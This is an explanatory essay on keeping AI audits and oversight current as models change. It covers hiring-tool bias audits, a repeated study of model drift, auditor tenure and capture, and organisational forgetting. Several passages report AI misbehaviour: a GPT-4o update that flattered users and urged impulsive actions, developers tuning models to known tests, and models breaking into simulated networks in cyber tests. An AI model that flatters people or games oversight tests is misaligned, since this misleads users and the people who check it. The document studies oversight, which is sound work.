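# Institutional memory and continuity in the oversight of fast-changing AI systems

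## What continuity in oversight means

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people who did not build an AI system check it and the companies that build or use it. Much of this happens through *one-off assessments*, in which a developer, an employer or a public authority engages testers, an audit firm or a group of citizens to report on one system at one time. The system keeps changing after their work ends. People who find this inadequate often ask for a *standing body*, an organisation or panel that persists between assessments even if its members change. Others worry that people who watch the same company for years grow too comfortable with it. The two sides disagree about how much of what overseers learn in one assessment should carry over into the next, by what means, and how much loss of independence is acceptable.

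### A hiring tool and its audit

New York City's Local Law 144, for example, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex and racial group, which is the share of its applicants the tool advances, then divides each rate by that of the most successful group to get an "impact ratio". In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. That just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

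Suppose the tool runs on a language model rented from an outside supplier, and the supplier changes the model a month after the audit. The tool now advances 50 men and 35 women from a similar pool. The ratio has fallen to 0.7, but the employer's website still shows 0.8 and may do so for another eleven months. An employer can rely on an audit for one year from its date, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the guide to the law from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, looked at hiring rules in New York, Colorado and the European Union and found no guidance on whether incremental changes require reassessment.

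*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change that can occur under an unchanged model name. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the supplier changes how it serves that model, for instance by altering a safety filter or a default setting. In *product drift*, the supplier replaces, redirects or retires the model that the name referred to. In both cases the employer's software keeps calling the same name, and nothing in the reply shows the change. Facchini uses *temporal validity* for the period during which an audit result still accurately describes what the name returns. In a test of AI investment screening, Facchini found one model whose pattern of bias had shifted within a year under the same name. The supplier knows when it makes such a change, but the employer has the duty to have the audit done, and DCWP states that the vendor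 is not responsible for it.

### What an assessment produces

Besides bias audits, assessments include *red-team exercises*, in which testers deliberately attack the system to find inputs that make it, say, give dangerous instructions or leak private data. *Reality Check* (2025) describes both expert exercises and public ones, in which people with no training in such attacks look for failures that specialists might not think of, including failures across languages and cultures. An exercise produces a collection of failures and the inputs that caused them. This collection can seldom be used to estimate an error rate, and a failure may be missing from it because nobody tested for it. Developers publish a selection of the findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists what the company may disclose in a system card, the document that accompanies a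 model's launch: which versions the testers saw and when, what they tested for, their backgrounds, and some examples that influenced decisions.

An *audit* compares a system or a company with a claim or a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for overseeing the developers of the most capable models, defines it as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, done so that others can trust the company's statements or its compliance with standards. An audit produces a conclusion with a stated scope, for example that the auditors reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. New York's bias audits are a limited version, since the law calls for rates and ratios but sets no pass mark and requires no action on the results.

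The organisers of a *citizen panel* recruit members of the public, often by lot, so that the group roughly resembles the population. The members hear experts, argue among themselves and write recommendations. They can judge whether a use of AI is acceptable and on what conditions, which an impact ratio cannot settle. But they depend on others to tell them what the system does, and their information goes out of date, as the auditor's does.

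### Four separate choices

Calls for "permanent" or "continuous" oversight tend to run together four choices that a designer can make separately:

1. How often does someone assess the system?
2. Does the assessing body persist between assessments?
3. Do its members stay?
4. Who appoints and pays them?

An agency with a permanent mandate may lose a third of its technical staff every year, so that most of the people who tested a developer's model three years ago have left. Conversely, a developer may convene a new red team for each launch and disband it afterwards, but invite the same dozen specialists each time because few others have the skills. Although each exercise is formally separate, those specialists have long *tenure*, which is the length of time a given person or firm has overseen the same organisation.

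The frequency of checks varies independently of both and currently depends heavily on the jurisdiction. New York requires a yearly audit. Colorado's legislature passed a law requiring annual impact assessments, but replaced it before it took effect and dropped the requirement, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. In the European Union, the duties for high-risk AI used in employment now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, the National Law Review reports. None of these timetables determines whether the same people would do the checking each time.

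How overseers are appointed and paid matters because an overseer who wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) sort auditors into public bodies, auditors appointed by a public authority, auditors selected by the audited company, and the company's own staff. New York's system relies on private auditors, and DCWP keeps no list of approved ones. Its guide rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a financial interest in either company. These grounds do not include the length of the relationship, so an auditor in a tenth year with the same client would count as no less independent than one in the first. Brundage and colleagues point out that such tests also miss auditors who may feel that future work or continued access depends on their findings,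 even when their payment does not.

### Where a body keeps its memory

*Institutional memory* is what a body retains about past systems, findings and promises. It exists in people, records and routines, and each can fail while the others survive.

Some of what overseers know is never written down. An evaluator who has tested a developer's last four models may know which engineer can explain a strange log, which kinds of attack have gotten past the safety filters, and which of the company's past assurances turned out to be incomplete. She takes this knowledge with her when she leaves, sometimes to a job at the developer.

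Records show which version the testers examined, with what settings, what they found, and by what date the company promised to fix it. A newcomer can read them if somebody kept them in usable form. New York's bias audits show how easily such records are lost. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and noticed employers and auditors replacing the old year's report with the new one at the same web address. They knew of no central public archive. One report disappeared from its website before they had properly preserved it, so they had to drop it from their data. For 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 they found a successor from 2024, but without version numbers they could not tell whether a changed ratio reflected a changed tool. Almost all of those successors came from the same auditor as the year before, so the public record of earlier audits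 was vanishing even where the auditor had stayed. City enforcement did not obviously make up for this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

Routines are procedures that people repeat without having to remember who began them or why, such as running the same tests on every new version or opening each review with the unresolved findings of the last. Software can preserve many of these routines. The mandate of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, changed twice in 15 months, but anyone can still use Inspect, the testing software the institute released openly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts this as only a partial safeguard,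 because tools don't give anyone the authority to act on the results. Developers can also exploit routines in a way they mostly can't exploit people's memories. A developer who knows the tests can tune a model to them, and the results then improve each year even though the system is no safer.

### Capture, habituation and trust

An overseer who knows a company well may find more because they know where to look, or may report less. Both are *familiarity effects*, a neutral term for changes in what an overseer finds or reports that come from having dealt with the same organisation before. When reports grow milder over the years, at least two explanations are worth considering besides capture, the one critics often give.

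*Regulatory capture* is oversight that comes to serve the interests of the overseen organisation instead of the public. The overseer may hope for a job there, depend on its fees, or have absorbed its view of what is reasonable. Habituation does not depend on such interests. An evaluator who has read a warning in forty consecutive test logs stops noticing it, whether or not the company benefits. Ordinary trust differs from both because it can be justified. An auditor who has checked a developer's incident reports for three years and found them accurate may reasonably check fewer in the fourth and spend the time elsewhere. Trust becomes a problem when the auditor still relies on it after the basis for it has gone, because the supplier has replaced the model or the careful team has left.

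Capture, habituation and misplaced trust need different remedies. The obvious remedy for capture is to change who appoints and pays the overseer, or to restrict moves between the two organisations. A second reader may cure habituation without any change in pay. Misplaced trust calls for better information about what has changed since the last check. From outside, all three show up as a fall in reported problems, and so does real improvement by the company.

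### Four answers

The first common answer is *triggered reassessment*, which keeps one-off assessments but repeats them when the system changes rather than on a schedule. Facchini argues for this, and wants providers to announce the relevant events and mark every response with the version of the model that produced it. This approach needs no standing body, and each team can start without old loyalties. But someone has to notice the change and decide whether it matters. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers may update their systems far more often than makers of other regulated products, and that experts have not agreed how large a change should be before it invalidates an earlier finding. A new team also starts with only what the records contain.

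Others want a standing body with stable members, because some things take years to see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading developers. At the lowest, auditors work for weeks or a few months and take the company's statements largely at face value, at a very roughly estimated cost of $300,000 to $600,000. At the third, several audit organisations stay for years with full access and could detect most concealment. This could cost several million dollars a year, and the proposal treats such audits as at least very difficult today. It also requires their funding to come from a source other than the audited company. The design combines longer tenure with stricter independence, which suggests that its supporters see the danger too.

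A compromise is to keep the oversight body but change its people. *Rotation* means replacing the person, team or firm that oversees an organisation, by rule or by choice. Some countries require it for companies' financial auditors. Supporters expect a new overseer to take a *fresh look*, giving extra scrutiny to work a predecessor approved. *Staggered terms* end at different times, so only part of the membership changes at once and the remaining members can brief the newcomers. Both approaches require people who can take over. Brundage and colleagues prefer a broad pool of auditors to a small set of repeat ones, but concede that few people currently have the technical skills.

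The last answer is to keep the memory in records and automated monitoring, so that oversight depends less on particular people. This approach builds on *continuous auditing*, which accounting researchers introduced in 1989 because periodic audits left managers and auditors with stale information. *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence* (Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki, 2022) applies the idea to AI, defining it as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports human auditors by automatically and continuously checking an AI system against relevant norms and standards. In the hiring case, such a system might recompute the impact ratio each day and alert an auditor when it drops below 0.8. The auditor would then learn of the model's change in behaviour within days or weeks, depending on the number of applicants, even if the supplier announced nothing.

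The software compares behaviour with criteria fixed beforehand, so it will not detect a harm that nobody thought to measure. It also needs constant access, so Minkkinen and colleagues thought it most relevant, for now, to a company's internal auditors, who are the least independent kind. They judged few existing AI auditing tools and frameworks directly suitable.

Brundage and colleagues would combine these answers by examining slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they occur, and leaving fast-changing model behaviour to automated monitoring. Each finding would state the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. This settles fairly well how often to check, but not how long any one auditor should stay.

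### Borrowing evidence from other fields

The record of AI oversight is still too short to settle that question. The New York study had only 13 pairs of consecutive reports to compare, and nobody can yet observe how ten years with the same developer affect an evaluator. Researchers have measured some of what happens when the overseer stays or changes in fields with longer histories: inspection of factories, restaurants and drug plants, bank supervision, financial auditing, and permanent citizens' assemblies.

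Whether a result carries over from one setting to another depends on how alike they are. Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and financial reporting, on features that affect who should audit: the uncertainty and severity of the risks, public concern, market concentration, the cost of verifying claims, the sensitivity of the information, and the scarcity of the necessary skills. Several of these directly affect auditor tenure. A city with thousands of restaurants and a standard checklist can easily send a different inspector each time. AI has only a handful of leading developers, secret technical details and few qualified evaluators, so the same people will keep dealing with each other regardless of the rules. The study describes how oversight is arranged in each industry but does not measure how well it works, so it can help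 in choosing comparisons but cannot show which arrangement is best.

Studies of inspector tenure also need to account for how inspectors are chosen. If companies choose their own, lenient inspectors may last longest, and long tenure will then look like a cause of leniency when it is partly a result. Studies also need some independent sign of what inspectors missed, because a low number of reported violations can mean either that a factory is clean or that its inspector overlooked problems. Findings from slower-changing fields may overstate what an AI overseer gains by remembering particular systems. What an inspector remembers about a kitchen's drains may stay true for years, whereas a language model's known weak points may disappear with the next release and new ones take their place. Knowledge of the company, such as whom to ask and which promises it failed to keep, probably lasts longer.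 Even if remembering particular systems is less useful in AI oversight, there is no obvious reason to expect the risk of growing comfortable with a company to shrink in proportion.

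## Repeated tests of AI models

An assessment is useful for as long as it describes the system people are using. Anyone with access can check whether it still does by repeating the test later, but few have done so. In an early comparison, Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT, in March and June 2023. Facchini recounts that the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently after three months, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew when or how the company had updated them. Another team later found GPT-3.5 largely consistent across versions on 18 biases in managerial decisions, so how much a model appears to change depends on what one measures. Neither team examined how such changes affect a result that somebody already relies on, which is the subject of Facchini's own study.

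### Three waves of the same audit

Facchini imitated a tool that a venture capital fund might use to screen start-ups. The prompt told a language model that it was an experienced investor, described a young company with an AI language-learning product, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the wording of the pitch was identical except for the founder's name and university. The name signalled gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). The university was either a famous one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less famous one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The 36 names and six universities gave 216 possible founders, and each model judged each founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls per run.

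The first wave, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. Exactly a year later, Facchini tested the only one of the four still available, the successors of all four, and a model from Anthropic. The third wave, five weeks later in October 2026, covered six models and added five pitches from other industries. The three waves totaled 248,400 calls.

The main quantity is the *elite-education premium*, the extra money that a model gives to founders from the three famous universities. The premium suited repeated testing because it was large and every model seemed to have it, so a change over time would be visible. Facchini does not claim that the premium is unfair, since investors may have sound reasons for it.

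To compare models that hand out very different sums, the study uses *Cohen's d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the individual amounts vary. In the first wave, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 gave elite founders €16,950 more on average, and the standard deviation of its amounts was about €36,000, so d was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

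### The one model that kept its name

Three of the four models from 2025 were withdrawn or shut down within nine months of the audit. Together AI, the platform through which Facchini had accessed DeepSeek's model, stopped offering it on 14 May 2026. Mistral retired its model on 31 May, and Google shut its own down the next day. Only gpt-4.1 remained. Facchini had accessed it under a dated name, which is supposed to denote a fixed version.

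The audit of gpt-4.1 had measured nine effects: the elite premium, the premium for women, five comparisons of other origins with White Americans, and two comparisons of Chinese and British universities with American ones. Taken together, the nine effects differed a year later (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, differences this large would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. The elite premium fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37, and a premium for French names fell from 0.30 to zero. In an exploratory breakdown, nearly all of the fall in the elite premium came from the American pair of universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex changed by less than €500.

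The strength of the evidence for these individual changes depends on what counts as an observation. An auditor who cares only about these 36 names can treat every call to the model as an observation, and the fall in the elite premium is then statistically significant (p = 0.029). But an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about founders in general has only 36 observations, however often the model judges each name. Facchini therefore also ran a stricter test that groups the calls by name and corrects for the added risk of false positives from making nine comparisons. On that test, no single effect changed significantly, and the p-value for the elite premium was 0.585. Only the joint result held. An auditor could therefore conclude that the old audit no longer described the model, but not which of its figures had become wrong, which is a problem when the report consists of separate figures.

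The third wave helps to judge whether the change over the year exceeded ordinary variation. Over five weeks, gpt-4.1's elite premium went from 0.37 to 0.38, and no other effect changed detectably. For four of the nine effects, including the elite premium, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks. For three others, the two changes were similar in size, so ordinary variation could explain the change over the year.

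In 2025, Facchini's software recorded the name of the model it requested but not the name of the model that answered, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. The prompt files from the two years are byte-for-byte identical, so a change in the questions cannot explain the result. But the available records don't show whether OpenAI served the same model differently (version drift) or replaced it (product drift).

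### The same bias in different forms

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across every provider and wave. When Facchini tested six models on six pitches, it was positive and statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. A fund that learned in 2025 that language models favour graduates of famous universities would still have been right in 2026, but its estimate of the premium's size would have been wrong, as the comparison of each older model with its successor shows.

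| Provider | Older model and successor | Extra money for elite founders | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1, gpt-5.6-sol | €12,966, then €24,987 | 0.37, then 0.34 |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash, gemini-3.7-flash | €32,141, then €21,051 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1, V4-Pro | €31,421, then €75,055 | 0.24, then 0.77 |
| Mistral | large-2411, large-2512 | €24,084, then €19,691 | 0.23, then 0.51 |

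The last two columns do not always agree. Mistral's successor gave elite founders a smaller advantage in euros but a much larger one in d, because its amounts varied less. OpenAI's successor did roughly the opposite. An auditor who switched measures between years could report an improvement or a deterioration from the same data.

Taken together, the nine effects differed between the older model and its successor in all four pairs. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day, and the difference in their elite premium, considered by itself, did not remain significant after correction. The other three providers' models were tested a year apart, so those comparisons also reflect anything else that changed during that year. The change in the elite premium remained significant after the strictest correction only for DeepSeek's pair.

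DeepSeek's older model funded 59% of founders. The reported averages imply that it funded about 62% of the elite group and 56% of the others. Among those it funded, elite founders received €30,435 more. The successor funded about 91% of elite founders and 57% of the others, but among funded founders the gap was only €9,403. Most of the elite premium had shifted from the size of the investment to the decision whether to invest. An audit that measured only the amounts paid to funded founders would have recorded a fall of more than two thirds in the premium, although the overall advantage had more than doubled. New York's impact ratio, calculated for universities instead of sex or race, drops from about 0.89 to 0.63, which is well below the four-fifths mark.

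Facchini cites a similar case from outside language models. Mejia and Parker studied ride-sharing platforms that had changed what drivers could see of a passenger's request. The discrimination that earlier researchers had documented at the request stage was gone, but Mejia and Parker found discrimination in cancellations after the driver had accepted, which repeating the old measurement would have missed.

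A change can also appear in much less than a year. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 went from d = 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and the difference held up under the stricter test by founder name. The premium for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol seemed to halve over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17. But it had also swung from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, so Facchini regards the model as unstable rather than as having drifted. Each model, including Claude, had only one repeat, which is too few to show how much its results normally vary. A different result in a second audit does not prove that the first has expired, because the first may have been less precise than it looked.

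The study also covers only one kind of task, with invented founders and no real investment decisions. Facchini wrote the main hypotheses in their present form after collecting the first two waves, and presents the results from those waves as a check on whether the data fit the theory. Before the third wave, however, Facchini predicted that the premium would hold across pitches. Even so, the evidence that models disappear within a year is much stronger than the evidence about how any particular bias changes.

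### Notice from the providers

A change to a model would do less harm to an audit if the auditor heard of it in time. Facchini read the public documentation and terms of five model providers and of Together AI, and coded 43 passages on how they change, replace and retire models. The notice they promise for generally available models ranges from none, for Google's stable versions, to six months, for OpenAI's and Mistral's models. Together AI promises two or three weeks and Anthropic 60 days.

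In the two cases where Facchini could compare the promised notice with the actual notice, the provider gave half of what it had promised. Mistral announced the retirement of its 2025 model three months ahead. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. The promises appear in documentation that the provider can edit. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes, although large customers may have privately negotiated better terms.

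When a provider retires a model, the change has a date. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, less than two months after releasing the older model, and recorded the redirection in its changelog. Changes in how a provider serves the same model are harder to follow, although a new safety filter can matter as much to an audit of behaviour as a new model. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that the configuration of its infrastructure changes a few times a year and can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises that its fixed versions stay the same, but this excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

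Facchini coded these documents alone, with help from a language model. It is unknown whether a second reader would have classified them the same way, but readers can easily check the notice periods.

### Evidence anchoring and the yearly audit

Facchini explains these findings with *evidence anchoring*, a theory of when an audit result can still serve as evidence later on. This depends partly on whether the audited property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, for instance because developers train them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation that has to answer for the model controls changes to it. If a company runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines, it decides when the model changes, and an ordinary audit can remain valid. The difficult case is a property of the whole class in a model that an outside provider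 controls, because the provider decides when the audit stops being valid evidence, even though the bias persists.

The experiments cover only this difficult case. They would have contradicted the theory if the premium had vanished in the successor models or if those models had closely reproduced the old effects, but neither happened. Mainly the direction of the bias persisted from model to model. Facchini suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, so that the evidence remains useful when a model is replaced. Such an audit could support the warning that these models tend to favour elite graduates, but it could not show how large the effect is in the model now in use, which is what many rules concern.

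New York City's Local Law 144 is one of them. If its one-year limit had applied to all four of Facchini's 2025 models, audits dated 14 September 2025 would have stayed valid until the following September, more than three months after the last of the three withdrawals. The gpt-4.1 audit would have named the right model for the full year, but some of its figures would have been out of date. This is an analogy, since the law covers hiring and promotion, not investment, and does not count the prestige of a university.

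DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) requires employers to publish the date of the latest audit and a "distribution date", the day the employer began using the tool. Neither date shows when the model inside the tool last changed.

The rules on data add to the problem. An auditor must normally use *historical data*, the tool's past decisions about real applicants. The rules allow *test data*, such as invented applicants, only when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit. In one of the rules' examples, an employer that has used a tool for three years may base the audit on all three years of data and may not use test data. There is good reason for this rule, since it keeps the audit close to what happened to real people, but three years of decisions can come from several models.

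If an employer had used the older DeepSeek model for two and a half years and its successor for the last six months, with equal numbers of applicants from each group every month, the figures above would give a pooled impact ratio of about 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The ratio for the model now making the decisions would be 0.63. An auditor could separate the two periods if the employer had recorded which model answered each request, but the rules do not require that record. The auditor also could not use Facchini's method of testing the current model on invented candidates, because an employer with this much history is not allowed to rely on it.

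### An update that lasted four days

Facchini had to infer changes from a model's answers, but in one case the provider described the change itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

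OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, all under the same name. Each involved new training, so the changes count as product drift in Facchini's terms. The company did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outside assessment from the week before would have been wrong about ChatGPT for a few days and then roughly accurate again once OpenAI restored the old version, and an auditor who tested only in March and May might never have noticed the change.

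Repeating the assessment did not catch the problem either. OpenAI had tested the new version before release, and the results of its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to decide on release measured sycophancy, although people in the company had discussed the risk for some time. Triggered reassessment would have started on time, but the model would still have passed unless somebody had also thought of a new test. Public use exposed the fault, which fits the argument for monitoring systems after release in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026).

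Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who spent a good deal of time with each new model before launch, had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the measurements and the trial users were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is limited evidence for keeping experienced testers, because it is one case that the company described in hindsight, without reporting how often such impressions had been false alarms. The testers were also employees, so the case provides little evidence about outsiders who return to the same developer.

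### A test that two models beat at once

Biases may drift in either direction, but capabilities mostly grow, so a finding that a model cannot do something is especially likely to go out of date. The UK's AI Security Institute measures how well models can attack computer systems, partly by having them try to break into a simulated network called a *cyber range*. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest range so far. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12.

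OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026. It released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later, on 3 September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, about eleven weeks after that. A reassuring result for the July model would therefore not have been reliable evidence about the model OpenAI was offering in September. Some of the difference may be due to product line rather than release date, since OpenAI also makes a Sol version of GPT-6.2. The institute ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what the models were capable of, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

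The difference between the same two models was much smaller on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, includes short challenges that each test a single skill. The average success rate rose from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra in one category, from 85% to 100% in another, and only from 51% to 52% in a third. The first two rates were already near the maximum, which left little room for improvement, but the third had plenty of room. A new release can therefore make only part of an earlier assessment obsolete.

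Test results can change without a new model release. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier cyber range. The institute later received a newer checkpoint, a further-trained version of the model under the same name. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier version completed that range in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range that no model had solved before. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

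In the same post, the institute estimates how quickly such results become outdated. It tracks the length of tasks that models can complete on their own with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded even that trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. The institute warns that the estimate depends on few models and few long tasks.

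Tests go out of date too. The institute had spent five months building its hardest range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once every run succeeds, the success rate can't be used to tell which of two models is better. Other measures still can for a while. Constantin reports that the median time to a solution fell from 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute also limits how much text a model may process on each of its older, shorter tasks, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for the results to be informative. Anyone who wants to compare this year's model with last year's has to preserve such settings along with the results.

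### Who ran the tests

The same researcher's project ran all three waves of Facchini's study, but the comparison over time depended mostly on files. The saved prompts showed that the questions had not changed. There was no record of which model answered in 2025, so the cause of the change remained uncertain, and the researcher's continued presence could not make up for that. A newcomer with complete files might well have produced a better comparison, but one with only the existing files might not have thought to separate DeepSeek's funding decisions from its funding amounts. The study did not test whether experience with the earlier wave helped.

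These studies give good reason to repeat assessments, sometimes within weeks, and to revise the tests. None of them varied who did the assessing, so they do not yet give a reason to have the same people do it each time.

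## What theory predicts

Someone who has overseen a company for years may differ from a newcomer both in what she notices and in what she is willing to report. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, defined the quality of a financial audit as the probability, as judged by the market, that the auditor both discovers a fault in the client's accounts and reports it. An auditor who discovers 80% of faults and reports 90% of those reports 72% of all faults. So does one who discovers 90% and reports 80% of those, but the two shortfalls need quite different remedies. Theories of organisational memory are about discovery, while theories of capture are mostly about reporting.

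### Where knowledge sits and how fast it fades

Much of the research on organisational memory starts from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. *Technology Is Not Enough*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, lists the places where they thought an organisation keeps what it knows: individuals, culture, transformations, structure and ecology. In an AI testing institute, culture would include a shared sense of what counts as a serious failure. Transformations are procedures that turn inputs into outputs, such as a test protocol. Structure is the set of roles, such as who must sign off a report, and ecology is the physical layout of the workplace. *Technology Is Not Enough* also looked at electronic stores of information.

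When someone leaves an organisation, only the knowledge in that person's head goes with them. An institute with written protocols and a searchable archive should therefore lose less when it replaces an evaluator than a loose network of contractors would. But memory can also do harm. Walsh and Ungson warned that an organisation may automatically repeat a routine response when the situation calls for a new one. For example, an evaluator might skip a test because the last three models passed it.

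Economists usually describe the amount an organisation knows with a simple equation:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + new experience

K(t) is the stock of useful experience in period t, and λ (lambda) is the share of the old stock that survives from one period to the next. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and its knowledge grows for as long as it works. If λ is less than 1 and new experience arrives at a steady rate, the stock eventually levels off at the new experience per period divided by 1 − λ, because gains then only replace losses. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) gives several reasons why λ might be less than 1: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay.

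The best-known estimates of organisational forgetting come from the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards forgot quickly. Hidalgo, quoted by kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate at 15% to 25% a month and a later one by Peter Thompson at 3% to 6%. After a year without building, a yard would keep about 3% of its knowledge if it forgot 25% a month, and 69% if it forgot 3% a month. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used primary records from the National Archives to control for changes in the mix of ships, and concluded that the true rate "may well be zero". Because estimates for the same shipyards range from almost total loss within a year to none, they are not a reliable guide to the rate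 of forgetting in AI oversight.

Aircraft production is a cleaner case. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard used Lockheed's labour records for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first had taken. The hours then rose again, even though Lockheed's cumulative output kept growing. Annual output had varied between 4 and 42 planes, with layoffs and rehiring, and under the union contract a single vacancy could move as many as ten workers into unfamiliar jobs. Benkard tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977, and found that forgetting fitted the data much better. The estimated λ was 0.96 a month, so 61% of the firm's experience remained after a year. At that rate and with steady production, the firm's stock of experience would level off at 25 months' worth.

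*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of individual paramedics on ambulance runs to injured patients in Mississippi to separate the loss caused by people leaving from the loss caused by people forgetting. The shipyard and aircraft data do not separate the two. The study measures performance by the total time from the call to the end of the run, after allowing for the type of injury and other circumstances. About 25% of an ambulance company's experience survived a year. From one quarter to the next, companies kept 77% of the value of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but 37% of the value of the experience of those who had left. Departures accounted for about 62% of the overall loss.

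Paramedics who stayed also got slower after time without a run. Each day since the last run added about 0.07% to the time the next one took, or about 2% after a month. A panel that keeps the same members but meets only once a year might lose some of its skill in the same way.

These studies measured how long work took, whereas an overseer's main task is to notice things. David and Brachet cite earlier research in which speed faded more readily than accuracy, and skills faded fastest for tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. An evaluator who has to work out where a model might fail could therefore forget more slowly than a paramedic or a riveter. But Benkard noted that the industries where researchers had found forgetting were labour-intensive, had high turnover and relied on the learning of individual workers. Expert red-teaming also relies on individuals, much more than automated testing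 does.

### Reasons to keep quiet

George Stigler gave the economic theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971. He argued that an industry has a large, concentrated stake in how the state regulates it, while each member of the public has a small one, so the industry works harder to influence the regulator and usually gets its way. This explains why a company would try to influence its overseers, but it gives no particular reason to expect an overseer in her tenth year to be more lenient than one in her first.

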